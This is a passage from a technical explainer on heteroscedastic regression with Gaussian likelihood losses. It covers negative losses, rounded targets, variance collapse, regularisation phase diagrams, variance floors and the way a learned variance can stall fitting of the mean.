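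These data have almost no noise apart from rounding. The instrument recorded whole numbers, so each reading can be off by at most 0.5, and Nix and Weigend regarded any smaller error estimate as meaningless. In phases 2 and 3 they therefore set a minimum of 0.25, the square of 0.5, on the squared residuals used to train the variance output. This minimum is cautious, because rounding errors spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 have a variance of only 0.083. It also limits how heavily an example is weighted, since a predicted variance of 0.25 gives a precision of 4, however closely the network fits the example.

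A predicted variance combines noise and the network's own misfit, and here it measures mostly misfit because the noise is known and small. Rounding the target contributes at most 0.25 to the variance. On the evaluation data, the predicted standard deviations ranged from 0.50 to 6.92, so the largest predicted variance was about 48. Nix and Weigend used these values to map where their model was poor. It was worst at high predicted intensities, near the edges of the region that the data covered, and around sudden changes in the strength of the oscillation. Noise and misfit are not fully separated, because the 25 inputs are also rounded and a chaotic system amplifies small errors.

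| Laser data | Normalised error, training | Normalised error, new data | Average loss, training | Average loss, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After phase 1 (mean alone) | 0.00125 | 0.0156 | 1.941 | 7.213 |
| After phase 2 (variance alone) | 0.00125 | 0.0156 | 1.939 | 5.628 |
| After phase 3 (both together) | 0.00132 | 0.0139 | 1.725 | 5.564 |

Joint training made the error slightly larger on the training data and 11% smaller on 23,950 new points, so the weighting may have reduced overfitting. The predicted standard deviations fit the new data less well than the training data. On the training data, 69.4% of residuals lay within one predicted standard deviation and 94.9% within two, close to the Gaussian figures. On the new data the shares were 63.1% and 88.0%, and the correlation between predicted and actual errors fell from 0.557 to 0.366.

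The residuals outside two predicted standard deviations were often far outside. With the largest predicted standard deviation, 6.92, the log term of the loss is 2.85. Even if every prediction had been that wide, an average loss of 5.564 would require squared residuals to average 5.4 times the predicted variance, compared with 1 if the variance were correct. The 88% of residuals within two standard deviations can contribute at most 1.6 to that average. The remaining 12% must therefore have a root-mean-square size of more than five predicted standard deviations, which would be practically impossible if the residuals were Gaussian with the predicted variances.

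Nix and Weigend attribute the distorted coverage to non-Gaussian errors. Overfitting probably contributed, since the error on new data was about ten times the training error. The interpolation may have hidden the overfitting during training. Interpolated examples close together in time are nearly identical, and a random split puts some of them in each half, so residuals on half B would be almost as small as those on half A. Swapping the halves would then do little to keep the network from underestimating the variance.

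Even imperfect error bars help with forecasts several steps ahead, where a network uses its own predictions as inputs and one bad prediction makes the later ones worse. Nix and Weigend proposed trusting a chain of predictions more when it passes through regions of low predicted error. Another of their 1994 papers, *Predictions with Confidence Intervals (Local Error Bars)*, extends the error bars to these iterated forecasts and reports the best performance to date on the competition's own laser task.

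## Densities above one and negative losses

Every average loss that Nix and Weigend reported was positive, but many later papers report negative losses or, equivalently, log-likelihoods above zero. This is possible because a density can exceed one. A reader who mistakes a density for a probability will suspect a bug, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive.

### Height and area

Since a density is a probability per unit, only an area under its curve is a probability. The total area is always one, so a curve confined to a narrow range must be tall. If a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval of width 0.1, its density there is 10.

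The peak density of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ is 1/√(2πσ²), or about 0.399/σ. It exceeds one when σ is below about 0.399, and is about 39.9 at σ = 0.01. Probabilities still cannot exceed one, and an interval one standard deviation wide, centred on the mean, holds 38% of the outcomes whatever σ is. At σ = 0.01, the peak density times the width of that interval is 39.9 × 0.01 = 0.399, slightly more than 0.38 because the density is lower away from the mean.

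### The lowest average loss

At the true mean and variance, where the expected loss is lowest, the error term averages ½, which gives

½ ln(2πσ²) + ½ = ½ ln(2πeσ²) = 1.419 + ln σ.

For a given σ, the lowest attainable expected loss is 1.419 + ln σ, which is negative once σ is below about 0.242. Over a whole dataset, it is 1.419 plus the average of ln σ(x), so it depends only on the size of the noise. In Nix and Weigend's synthetic problem, the true mean and variance gave a loss of 0.441, which corresponds to a geometric mean standard deviation of 0.38.

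A loss that falls below zero during training does not indicate a fault. Adding a constant to the loss does not change its gradients, so crossing zero does not affect the optimisation.

A negative loss does not prove that a model is good. Seitzer and colleagues trained a network on a sine curve whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the best possible loss is −3.19. None of the optimiser settings they tried brought the RMSE below 0.1. A model with an RMSE of 0.1 and a constant predicted standard deviation of 0.1 has a loss of −0.88, even though its errors are ten times larger than the noise.

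### The effect of units

If we multiply every target, predicted mean and predicted standard deviation by c, the error term doesn't change, because r² and v are both multiplied by c². The log term, ½ ln v, rises by ln c. Changing metres to millimetres therefore adds ln 1000 ≈ 6.91 to the loss of every example.

Changing the units of the target can also change the sign of the loss. If journey times have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the lowest possible average loss is 2.11 with times in minutes, 6.21 in seconds and −1.98 in hours, for the same predictions.

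The difference between two models' losses on the same targets does not depend on the units, because ln c cancels, but the percentage difference does. A fall from 0.2 to 0.1 with targets in minutes is a 50% reduction, while in seconds the same fall is from 4.29 to 4.19, about 2%.

Losses on different datasets are not comparable. Tedesco and Finazzi (2026) make this point in *Agentic Distributional Regression*, which compares twelve density estimators on twelve datasets. On naval propulsion data, the twelve methods had losses from −5.61 to −2.80. On superconductor data, their losses ranged from 3.33 to 9.60. Because the targets have different scales, this does not mean that the worst method on the naval data predicted better than the best on the superconductor data. Tedesco and Finazzi therefore rank the methods within each dataset and average the ranks. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024), in *Probabilistic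 Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, instead use Cohen's d, a standardised difference between a method and a baseline.

The total log-likelihood also depends on the number of outputs. Seitzer and colleagues report a log-likelihood of 2,116 for a network that reconstructs images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so this is about 2.7 per pixel.

Most mismatches can be repaired by arithmetic:

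| Reported loss | Conversion to the full loss in original units |
|---|---|
| Targets divided by their standard deviation B | Add ln B for each target |
| Logarithms of the targets, z = ln y | Add ln y for each example |
| Constant ½ ln(2π) left out | Add 0.919 for each target |
| Base-2 logarithms (bits) | Multiply by 0.693 |

*MCD* (2022), a paper on density estimation, replaces any density below one millionth with one millionth. This caps the loss of each example at 13.8 and hides how large the worst errors are, and the uncapped average can't be recovered from the published one. The paper's table of negative log-likelihoods also has a note that higher values are better, when lower is normally better, so it is worth checking the sign before comparing results.

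### Checking a published figure

A useful baseline for any reported loss is a Gaussian that uses the RMSE as its standard deviation for every input. The RMSE is the best constant standard deviation, and it gives an average loss of 1.419 + ln(RMSE).

Sluijterman and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.0717 and a log-likelihood of 1.27 on Kin8nm, a benchmark built from a simulated robot arm. The baseline, a Gaussian with a constant standard deviation equal to that RMSE, gives a log-likelihood of 1.22. The variance head therefore added only about 0.05, and the rest comes from the small units of the target. The reported value must be in original units and include the ½ ln(2π) term, although Sluijterman and colleagues standardised the targets for training and left that term out of their printed loss. Without the term, the baseline would be 2.14.

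The same check on more of their results, for networks that learned the mean and variance together from the start with one weight penalty, changes the order of the datasets:

| Dataset | RMSE | Log-likelihood | Constant-spread baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin8nm | 0.0717 | 1.27 | 1.22 | 0.05 |
| Yacht | 8.87 | −0.60 | −3.60 | 3.00 |
| Red wine quality | 0.653 | −0.99 | −0.99 | 0.00 |
| Boston housing | 3.56 | −2.61 | −2.69 | 0.08 |
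| Concrete | 6.41 | −3.37 | −3.28 | −0.09 |

Kin8nm has the highest log-likelihood, but the varying spread helped far more on the yacht data. On the concrete data, the varying spread did worse than a constant one. This constant baseline is hard to beat because it uses the RMSE on the test data, which nobody knows in advance. A large gain can also come from poor means, as it did for the yacht network, because a spread that is wide where the mean is wrong and narrow elsewhere easily beats a constant one.

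### Rounded and repeated targets

Liu, Wu and Meeker (2015), in *Understanding and Addressing the Unbounded “Likelihood” Problem*, observe that all recorded data are discrete because measurements are rounded or grouped. A journey recorded as 21 minutes lasted between 20.5 and 21.5 minutes. The density at 21 approximates the probability of that interval well as long as the predicted spread is wide compared with one minute. When the spread is much narrower, the density can grow without limit.

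Suppose every trip on a short shuttle route takes between 2.5 and 3.5 minutes and is recorded as 3. A network that predicts a mean of exactly 3 can lower its loss by 2.30 each time it divides its standard deviation by ten. The loss on held-out trips also falls, because they are recorded as 3 too. Checking the held-out loss therefore does not expose this problem, although it does expose a network that shrinks its variance because it has memorised its training targets (the subject of the next section). *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes the same effect in models of images, whose pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A continuous density fitted to such data can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood even on test images.

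A single Gaussian can exploit repeated values only where it can predict the recorded value exactly. If it predicts a wine score of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the score is 6, the error term in the loss is 5,000. A mixture of Gaussians can avoid this penalty by putting only 1% of its weight on a component with a standard deviation of one millionth, centred on a common value. Targets equal to that value then have a loss of about −8.3, while the loss on all other targets rises by only about 0.01. *Neural Likelihoods via Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2018) reports that mixture networks placed very narrow components on single points in small public datasets, and calls the resulting high test likelihood an artefact.

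If the targets come in steps of width w, a density that is nearly flat across each step cannot exceed 1/w, so its loss cannot be below ln w. An average loss below ln w therefore means that some of the predicted curves have peaks narrower than the recording step. Wine scores come in steps of 1, so the limit is ln 1 = 0. The red wine loss in the table above is 0.99, so the single Gaussian shows no sign of this problem.

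Repeated targets are common in benchmarks. Dheur and Ben Taieb examined 57 regression datasets and found that in 44 of them more than half of the targets occur at least twice. In 13, the ten most frequent values cover more than half of the data. The wine dataset has only seven distinct target values. Kin8nm has no repeats, so its positive log-likelihood comes only from the small scale of its targets. Other targets are only partly discrete. *Improved Information Gain Estimates for Decision Tree Induction* (2012) notes that Boston house prices are in steps of 100 dollars, and that the burned area in a forest fire dataset is exactly zero for about half of the records.

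Such data can distort the ranking of methods. Dheur and Ben Taieb tested a training method that recalibrates the predicted distribution at every step. On the more discrete datasets, it tended to lower the NLL but raise the continuous ranked probability score, which also depends on how far the predicted distribution lies from the observed value. They explain that the method can put a high likelihood on a few values and neglect the rest of the distribution. They left the 13 most discrete datasets out of their main analysis, but their conclusions held when those datasets were included.

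### The probability of the rounding interval

The remedy is to compute the probability of the interval that the recorded value stands for. With F for the predicted cumulative distribution, the probability that an outcome lies below a given value, the loss for a target y recorded in steps of w is

−ln [F(y + w/2) − F(y − w/2)].

The bracket is a true probability, so it never exceeds one and the loss is never negative. For a trip recorded as 21 minutes and a predicted mean of 21, the two losses compare as follows:

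| Predicted standard deviation (minutes) | Density loss | Interval probability | Interval loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.61 | 0.197 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.683 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | −1.38 | nearly 1 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | −3.69 | nearly 1 | 0.00 |

When the predicted distribution is much wider than the rounding interval, the density loss and the interval loss nearly agree, up to a constant. Once nearly all of the distribution lies inside the interval, narrowing the distribution further barely lowers the interval loss.

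Liu and colleagues call this the correct likelihood and regard the density as an approximation to it. They give conditions under which the two lead to the same estimates as the rounding becomes finer. The recording step is usually clear from the data. When it isn't, the analyst has to choose a width, and the choice affects the estimates.

The interval loss does not depend on units, because the interval is rescaled along with the targets. But it does depend on the width w. Halving w adds about 0.69 to the loss where the predicted spread is much wider than w, so a fair comparison of two models needs the same intervals. In single precision, F rounds to exactly 1 beyond about 5.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the difference between its values at the two ends of the interval becomes zero and the loss becomes infinite. Computing the mirror-image interval in the lower tail, which has the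 same probability because the Gaussian is symmetric, avoids this for all but extreme errors.

Intervals also allow comparisons between different types of model. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) divides the range of the target into ten bins and scores every model by the negative log of the probability it assigns to the correct bin, whether the model predicts a density or a list of bin probabilities. A model that assigns equal probability to all ten bins scores 2.30. The bins are coarse, and the score does not reward precision within a bin.

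Another remedy keeps the density loss but adds random noise to the targets. For whole-number data, the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, so each recorded value is spread over its whole interval. A narrow spike then gives high density only to the few noisy targets that land on it and low density to the rest. Theis and colleagues prove that the average log density of the noisy data cannot exceed the log probability of the interval from y to y + 1. Lowering the density loss on noisy data therefore lowers an upper bound on the interval loss, which is the loss that matters.

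Tedesco and Finazzi used this method for counts of page views and edits on 1,000 Wikipedia articles. They added the noise once, before taking logarithms, so every method had the same targets. Their version of the forest-fire data also contains added noise. One of the densities they fitted to it has a narrow Gaussian near zero, with a weight of 0.45, for the fires with no recorded burned area. Without the noise, the data would not limit the height of that peak.

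## How the predicted variance collapses to zero

Variance collapse lowers only the training loss, whereas rounded targets can lower the held-out loss too. The predicted variances shrink towards zero because the network has fitted the training targets so closely that almost no residual error remains, and the loss on new examples then rises sharply. The underlying cause is a bias that also affects ordinary linear regression.

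### The bias in small samples

Suppose the noise has the same variance σ² everywhere, and least squares fits a linear model with p weights to n examples. The noise can vary in n independent directions, and the fit can follow it in p of them. The residuals keep only the noise in the other n − p directions, so the average squared residual is, in expectation,

(n − p)/n × σ².

With n = 100 and p = 90, the estimated variance is a tenth of the true variance. The model has also fitted noise, which makes its predictions worse. For new targets at the same inputs, the average squared error is (1 + p/n)σ², or 1.9σ², which is 19 times the estimated variance.

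If the noise is constant, dividing the sum of squared residuals by N − p instead of N removes the bias in the estimated variance, where N is the number of observations and p is the number of fitted parameters. *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise* (Bishop and Qazaz) explains the case of a single unknown mean, where the uncorrected estimate is on average (N − 1)/N times the true variance. For networks with a weight penalty, *Regularisation of Mixture Density Networks* (Hjorth, 1999) describes dividing by N minus the effective number of parameters, which counts each weight as a fraction between 0 and 1 according to how firmly the data determine it. No such correction works after an exact fit, because the residuals and the divisor are both zero.

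The problem is harder for a variance head because the bias differs between examples. The leverage h of an example is how much its own prediction moves when its target moves by one unit. The example's expected squared residual is (1 − h)σ², while the expected squared error for a new target at the same input is (1 + h)σ². Isolated examples tend to have high leverage, so the variance head gets its smallest labels at the inputs where the mean is least certain.

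### How the weighting speeds up the collapse

The variance can collapse even when the mean is not flexible. Suppose the variances of the two instruments that read 10 and 13 are now unknown, and we start with a common mean of 11. The squared residuals are 1 and 4, and using them as variances gives a weighted mean of 10.6. Recomputing the variances and the mean gives 10.18, and then 10.01. The mean converges to the first reading, and that instrument's estimated variance goes to zero. Nothing in the data shows that either instrument is better, and starting from 12 would have sent the second instrument's variance to zero instead.

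In *Degeneracy in Heteroscedastic Regression Models*, Li and Chan (2000) found that maximum likelihood in classical regression estimates some variances as zero, whatever the observed values are, if the model's structure is badly chosen. They also derived the exact conditions under which this happens.

A network that fits one training target exactly has the same problem. The residual is zero, so the loss for that example is only the log term, which has no lower limit. The gradient for the log-variance is then ½ at any variance, so training keeps lowering the log-variance at a steady rate. The gradient for the variance itself is 1/(2v), which grows as the variance shrinks. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that this drives the variance to zero at an accelerating rate. Hjorth says that an exponential output discourages zero variances, but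 such an output only prevents the variance from reaching exactly zero.

Residuals that are small but not zero shrink too. As the variance falls, the gradient pulls the mean more strongly towards the target, which lowers the residual and then the variance again. Eventually the steps become too large. If gradient descent with step size η acts directly on the mean, each step multiplies the residual by 1 − η/v, so the residual grows once v is below η/2. With a step size of 0.001, this happens below a standard deviation of about 0.022. The training loss can then jump.

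### The price on new data

Suppose the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.001 for a new input and a mean that is off by 0.1. The squared-error term is 5,000 and the total loss is 4,994, whereas a predicted standard deviation of 0.1 would have given a loss of −0.88. One such example in a thousand adds about 5 to the average loss.

The problem does not show up on the training data. Training adjusts the constant term of a log-variance output until r²/v averages 1 over the training examples, so the predicted variances match the squared residuals on average even when both are far too small. In the linear example with 90 weights, this ratio would average 1 on the training data and 19 on new targets.

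Bishop and Qazaz measured the effect on a toy problem with one input and noise variance that grows with the square of the input. They generated 100 datasets of ten points each, trained on each and tested on the other 99. The models for the mean and the precision had only five weights each. Maximum likelihood sometimes gave extremely low test log-likelihoods when the fitted curve passed close to a training point. Even excluding those cases, its average test log-likelihood was −17.1, against −1.38 for a Bayesian method that averages over possible mean functions. Both methods used the same mild weight penalty, so the penalty alone did not prevent maximum likelihood from underestimating the variance.

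A network can predict the mean well even when its predicted variance has collapsed and is almost useless for estimating its errors. Jordahn and colleagues note that a highly overparameterised network's error on new data can keep falling after it has fitted every training target, an effect called double descent.

### Collapse in mixtures and under a wrong loss

In a mixture density network, individual components can collapse. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) measures how often this happens in models of how long people watch videos. With twelve Gaussian components, 47.88% of the predicted components had a standard deviation below 0.001. The same model showed no collapse with three or six components. Adding a penalty on the variances removed the collapse at every threshold tested.

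A variance head can also collapse because the loss is wrong. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines a learned model of a robot's dynamics whose code draws a random sample from the predicted Gaussian and computes the sample's squared error. The expected value of this loss is r² + v, where r is the error of the predicted mean and v is the predicted variance. It is lowest at v = 0 for any mean, so more data would not prevent the collapse. On synthetic data whose noise varied 25-fold across the inputs, the variance head trained this way predicted noise 22 times below the true level and did not track its changes. When the model was trained instead with a Gaussian likelihood that the developers had left unused in the code, the ratio of predicted to true noise was 0.98.

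### Penalties on both functions

The usual way to prevent memorising is to penalise complexity, and a mean-variance network has two functions to penalise. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, study the effect of each penalty without tying the analysis to one network design. They replace the two networks with smooth functions for the mean and the precision Λ, and measure the roughness of each function by its average squared slope. Their objective is

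ρ × average of ½(Λr² − ln Λ) + (1 − ρ) × [γ × roughness of the mean + (1 − γ) × roughness of the precision].

Both ρ and γ lie between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ sets the weight of the data against the penalties, and γ sets the mean's share of the total penalty. For actual networks, the penalties use the sum of squared weights instead of the roughness.

With ρ = 1 there is no penalty, and Wong-Toi and colleagues prove that no solution exists. At a minimum of the loss, both derivatives must be zero, which requires Λr = 0 for the mean and Λr² = 1 for the precision. No finite Λ and r satisfy both.

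They also prove that penalising only one function leaves the objective unbounded below. Suppose the mean passes through every target and the precision is a constant C. A penalty on the precision's slope is then zero, and a penalty on the mean's slope does not depend on C, so raising C lowers the objective without limit. The argument applies to a finite set of observed targets, not to the full data distribution.

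Wong-Toi and colleagues conclude that both penalties are necessary, but the same construction works even when both are present, because the constant precision still has no slope and the mean's penalty is still a fixed amount. Their proof that a solution exists therefore also assumes an upper limit on the precision, which they describe as a mathematical convenience that could be as large as 2^100. With a limit that large, the best solution may be a collapsed one, so the theorem does not guarantee a useful minimum.

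According to the equations for the minimum, the effective strength of the smoothing penalty is inversely proportional to the density of the data. The penalty is therefore strongest in sparse regions, where single examples have high leverage.

### Regions of the phase diagram

Wong-Toi and colleagues trained networks over a grid of ρ and γ, and solved the smooth-function version numerically for comparison. Both methods gave similar maps with five regions, which they call a phase diagram by analogy with physics. The descriptions below follow the earlier version of the work, *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2023).

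| Penalties | Predicted mean | Predicted spread |
|---|---|---|
| Strong on both functions | Flat | Constant |
| Strong on the mean, weaker on the precision | Flat | Adapts to the residuals |
| Moderate on the mean, very weak on the precision | Does not overfit | Matches each residual exactly |
| Weak overall, or very weak on the mean | Passes through nearly every target | Close to zero |
| A narrow band between these | Follows the main pattern | Follows the noise |

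In the 2025 diagram, "variance collapse" labels the region where the spread matches each residual. The variances shrink to zero along with the residuals in a different region, where the mean memorises the targets.

The flat mean is the opposite failure, in which the network treats the whole pattern in the data as noise. Suppose the targets are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the predicted mean is flat, and each predicted variance equals that example's squared residual. The average training loss is then 0.78. The true mean and variance give a loss of 1.419 + ln σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is lower than 0.78 only if σ is below 0.53. The flat mean therefore has a lower training loss than the true mean and variance unless the true mean explains more than 72% of the variance in the targets.

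The boundary between memorising and flatness is often sharp. Networks with the same penalties but different random starting weights sometimes ended up on opposite sides of it. The boundary also depends on the dataset, so penalties tuned on one problem may fail on another.

### A search along one line

Testing every combination of two penalties requires many training runs. Wong-Toi and colleagues used 22 values of each, or 484 combinations. The diagonal ρ = 1 − γ crossed the useful region on every dataset they tried, so they suggest searching only there. Relative to the data fit, the penalty on this line is γ for the precision and γ²/(1 − γ) for the mean. At γ = 0.01 these are 0.01 and about 0.0001, so the precision gets a much stronger penalty. This agrees with the advice of Sluijterman and colleagues, who tuned the two penalties separately. Nobody has proved that the diagonal always crosses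 the useful region.

The tests compared the chosen network with an ensemble of six networks trained separately without penalties. Four datasets were small public benchmarks with standardised targets, and the fifth was the sunlight variable of ClimSim, a large set of climate simulations. The spread error is the mean squared difference between the predicted standard deviation and the absolute residual. Lower is better in every column.

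| Dataset | Training examples | Mean squared error, penalised | Spread error, penalised | Calibration error, penalised | Mean squared error, six networks | Calibration error, six networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 687 | 0.106 | 0.303 | 0.247 | 2.25 | 0.066 |
| Housing | 337 | 1.22 | 0.761 | 0.065 | 155 | 0.133 |
| Power | 6,379 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.223 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| Yacht | 204 | 0.0077 | 0.0076 | 0.304 | 6.27 | 0.046 |
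| ClimSim | 10.1 million | 0.289 | 0.118 | 0.150 | 1.01 | 0.192 |

The unpenalised networks often diverged, and their mean predictions were far worse than those of the penalised networks on every dataset except Power, which has many examples and only four inputs. On ClimSim the penalised network was better on every measure, and its spread error was well below its mean squared error, so its predicted spread was informative.

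The results on the smaller datasets are less convincing, because several of the chosen networks seem to have collapsed to zero variance. A predicted standard deviation of zero would make the spread error equal to the mean squared error, and the two are nearly equal on Power and Yacht. On a synthetic sine curve, both were 0.797 and the calibration error was 0.250. If the calibration error is the average gap between nominal and observed quantile levels, it is exactly 0.25 when the predicted spread is zero and the targets fall above and below the predicted mean equally often. The selection rule makes collapse likely, because it picked the penalties by their errors on the training data, where a network that memorises the targets scores best. On the housing data, an error of 1.22 that barely varied over six runs suggests a flat mean instead.

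### Floors and clamps

The simplest guard is a minimum variance. Seitzer and colleagues add 10⁻⁸ to the variance and cap it at 1,000. In PyTorch, a neural network library, *torch.nn.functional.gaussian_nll_loss* raises any smaller variance to 10⁻⁶ by default. A floor prevents division by zero and gives the loss a lower limit, but it does not make the predicted spread realistic. A variance of 10⁻⁶ is a standard deviation of 0.001, which is the prediction that gave a loss of 4,994 in the example above. If the variance is instead at a floor of 10⁻⁸, the same error of 0.1 gives a loss of about 500,000.

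The right value for a fixed variance floor depends on the units of the target, so it should be based on knowledge of the measurements, as Nix and Weigend's minimum for the laser data was.

PyTorch also ignores its variance floor when it computes gradients. When the network's raw variance is below the floor, the gradient keeps pushing it down if the squared residual is smaller than the floor, although the loss no longer changes. If the squared residual is larger, the gradient pushes the variance back up. An ordinary clamp would give a zero gradient below the floor, so the variance could get stuck there.

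A smoother method bounds the log-variance from both sides. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) describes it for networks that predict how a robot or simulated system will move. With s for the log-variance and s_min and s_max for its limits, the network first computes s′ = s_max − softplus(s_max − s) and then s″ = s_min + softplus(s′ − s_min). If the limits are −10 and 0, a log-variance of −5 passes through almost unchanged and one of −20 becomes about −10. The limits are learned, and a small penalty pulls them together so that they stay near the extremes in the training data.

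This design mainly addresses inputs far from the training data, where nothing in the loss controls the variance. It protects only weakly against memorising. If every residual is zero, the average loss pushes the lower limit down with a gradient of ½, and a small penalty is too weak to stop this. A fixed lower limit would not move, but it would then act as a variance floor.

### A known measurement variance

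In some experiments the size of the measurement error is known. *Determination of the HERA coherent diffractive J/ψ production cross section* (Baihaqi, Setyadi and colleagues, 2025) fits a network to 108 measurements of how often collisions at the HERA particle accelerator produce a particle called the J/ψ, each with a published error. The loss uses the total variance δ² + v, where δ is the published error, converted to the logarithmic scale of the targets, and v is the variance the network learns.

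The total variance cannot fall below δ², so the loss has a lower limit and no measurement can get a weight above 1/δ². A measurement with a 10% error has a δ of about 0.1 and a maximum weight of 100. The variance limit has a physical meaning and differs between measurements, unlike an arbitrary floor. This limit matters here because the network has 6,626 weights and only about 87 training examples.

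The learned part can still collapse. If the network fits the targets more closely than their published errors, v goes to zero, and the prediction omits any real scatter beyond those errors. Baihaqi and colleagues added a weight penalty and stopped training early to limit this. Their final error bar includes the learned variance and the disagreement among 100 networks, but leaves out δ². It is therefore reasonable for the uncertainty of the underlying curve, but too narrow for a new measurement. They report a standard deviation of 0.92 for the test errors divided by the error bars, close to the ideal of 1. However, the test set had only about 11 measurements, and the results fluctuated widely in repeated trials with other splits.

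### Weight penalties

A weight penalty addresses the cause of the collapse, because it can stop the mean from fitting every target exactly. It has to be strong enough to do this but not so strong that the mean becomes flat. Jordahn and colleagues object that tuning the penalty is often infeasible for large networks, and that limiting the mean may lose the accuracy such networks gain after an exact fit.

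Even with a penalty on the variance head's weights, the loss can fall without limit. This can happen when the head has three layers, piecewise-linear units and no constant terms, and outputs the log-variance. Doubling every weight then multiplies the output by eight but the penalty by only four. If the mean fits every target exactly and the output is negative at every training input, scaling up the weights eventually lowers the loss without limit. In practice, training starts with small weights, and a sufficiently strong penalty may keep them small. The networks of Wong-Toi and colleagues avoid the problem by predicting the precision through a softplus, which makes the log-precision grow much more slowly than the penalty.

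Neither kind of penalty corrects the labels, so the predicted variances stay too low unless the variance head learns from examples that were not used to fit the mean, as in Nix and Weigend's second phase.

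## How a learned variance can spoil the mean

A network whose variances have collapsed may still predict the mean well. But if the variance instead grows where the mean is still poor, it can stop the mean from improving. Nix and Weigend warned of this in 1994, and Seitzer and colleagues analysed it in detail nearly thirty years later.

### The loop

Examples with large early errors get large predicted variances, which give them little weight in the fit of the mean. Their errors therefore stay large, which keeps their variances large. Where the network already fits well, the predicted variance shrinks and the examples get more weight.

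Suppose the predicted variance matches the squared residual, so that v = r². The gradient for the mean then has size |r|/v = 1/|r|. An example with an error of 0.01 has a gradient of size 100, and an example with an error of 1 has a gradient of size 1. Under squared error the sizes would be 0.01 and 1. The examples that the mean already fits well therefore have the largest gradients, a self-amplifying effect that Seitzer and colleagues call "rich get richer".

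The variance head is correct throughout, because the predicted variance covers misfit as well as noise. Down-weighting points with high predicted variance is appropriate when that variance comes from noise, but harmful when it comes from a curve the network has not yet learned.

### A sine curve that the network fails to learn

Seitzer and colleagues showed the effect on targets generated as y = 0.4 sin(2πx) plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Training with squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates, but with the Gaussian loss the network had still not fitted the curve after 10 million. It first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance that matched the residuals around it. It then slowly began to fit the curve from the left, while the rest of its prediction stayed flat with a large variance.

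The failure also occurred with other random starting weights and optimiser settings. Across a grid of network sizes and learning rates, larger networks and larger learning rates did somewhat better, but most combinations still failed.

An example shows why the network stays stuck. A flat line through a sine of amplitude 0.4 leaves residuals with a root mean square of 0.283, so the matching variance is 0.08. In the well-fitted part, the variance is 0.0001, which is the variance of the noise. Suppose a change in the shared weights moves one badly fitted prediction, with a residual of 0.283, 0.01 closer to its target and moves one well-fitted prediction 0.01 away from the true curve. Under squared error, the first example's loss falls by 0.0028 and the second's rises by 0.00005, so the total loss falls. Under the Gaussian loss, the first falls by 0.035 and the second rises by 0.5, so the total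 loss rises.

Seitzer and colleagues name another condition for the stall. Errors above and below the flat line balance, so shifting the whole line doesn't help, and the network has to bend its function in that region. They measured its ability to do this by how much the slopes of the last hidden layer's features vary around each input. The variation was small everywhere at first, then grew in the regions that the network went on to fit and stayed small where it was stuck.

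### The weighting as a change of sampling

Seitzer and colleagues also describe the weighting as a change in the training data. Let P(x, y) be the distribution of the data and v(x) the predicted variance, and define

P̃(x, y) = P(x, y) / (Z v(x)),

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The average gradient of the Gaussian loss with respect to the mean equals Z times the gradient of the squared error under P̃. The mean therefore learns as it would from squared error on a dataset in which high-variance examples are rare.

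If the network in the sine test had fitted half of the inputs and predicted a flat line for the other half, the flat half would supply only about one example in 800. In the actual run, the effective probability of drawing a given point from the badly fitted region fell to about 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻³ under uniform sampling.

The same thing happened on data from Fetch-PickAndPlace, a simulated robot arm that moves objects. Seitzer and colleagues compared the Gaussian loss's sampling probabilities with those implied by the squared residuals of a network trained on squared error. The Gaussian loss gave many examples far lower probabilities and effectively never sampled some of them. In ObjectSlide, a simpler simulation of one object moving along a line, the network fitted the easy examples very accurately but left a long tail of large errors. The neglected examples were the most important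 ones, because they recorded the physical interactions that the model was meant to predict. With the best settings found for each loss, the RMSE on ObjectSlide was 0.0192 with the Gaussian loss and 0.0068 with squared error.

In such cases, a flat RMSE curve doesn't reliably show that training has finished. Seitzer and colleagues point out that the weighting can keep shifting towards examples whose errors are already tiny, and reducing those errors further barely changes the RMSE. A histogram of the errors on a logarithmic scale shows this shift.

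### Two valleys with a ridge between them

Sluijterman and colleagues reproduced the sine failure with 1,000 points and found that longer training did not fix it. They add an explanation based on the shape of the loss and illustrate it with a problem that needs no network. The data are 100 points from a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and 100 points from a Gaussian with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1. The model has a separate variance for each group but only one mean for both.

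If we ignore sampling error, the best variances for a shared mean m are 0.25 + (m − 2)² and 0.01 + (m − 5)². With these variances, the average loss is 1.419 plus a quarter of the sum of their logarithms.

| Shared mean | Best standard deviation, first group | Best standard deviation, second group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 1.62 |
| 3.5 | 1.58 | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 3.04 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

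The loss has a minimum near 2 and a much deeper one near 5, with a ridge at about 3.4. Gradient descent on the mean, starting at 3, settles at about 2.09. There the second group's residuals are about 2.9 and the first group's average residual is about 0.09, yet the two groups contribute gradients of equal size to the mean, because the second group's variance has grown to 8.5.

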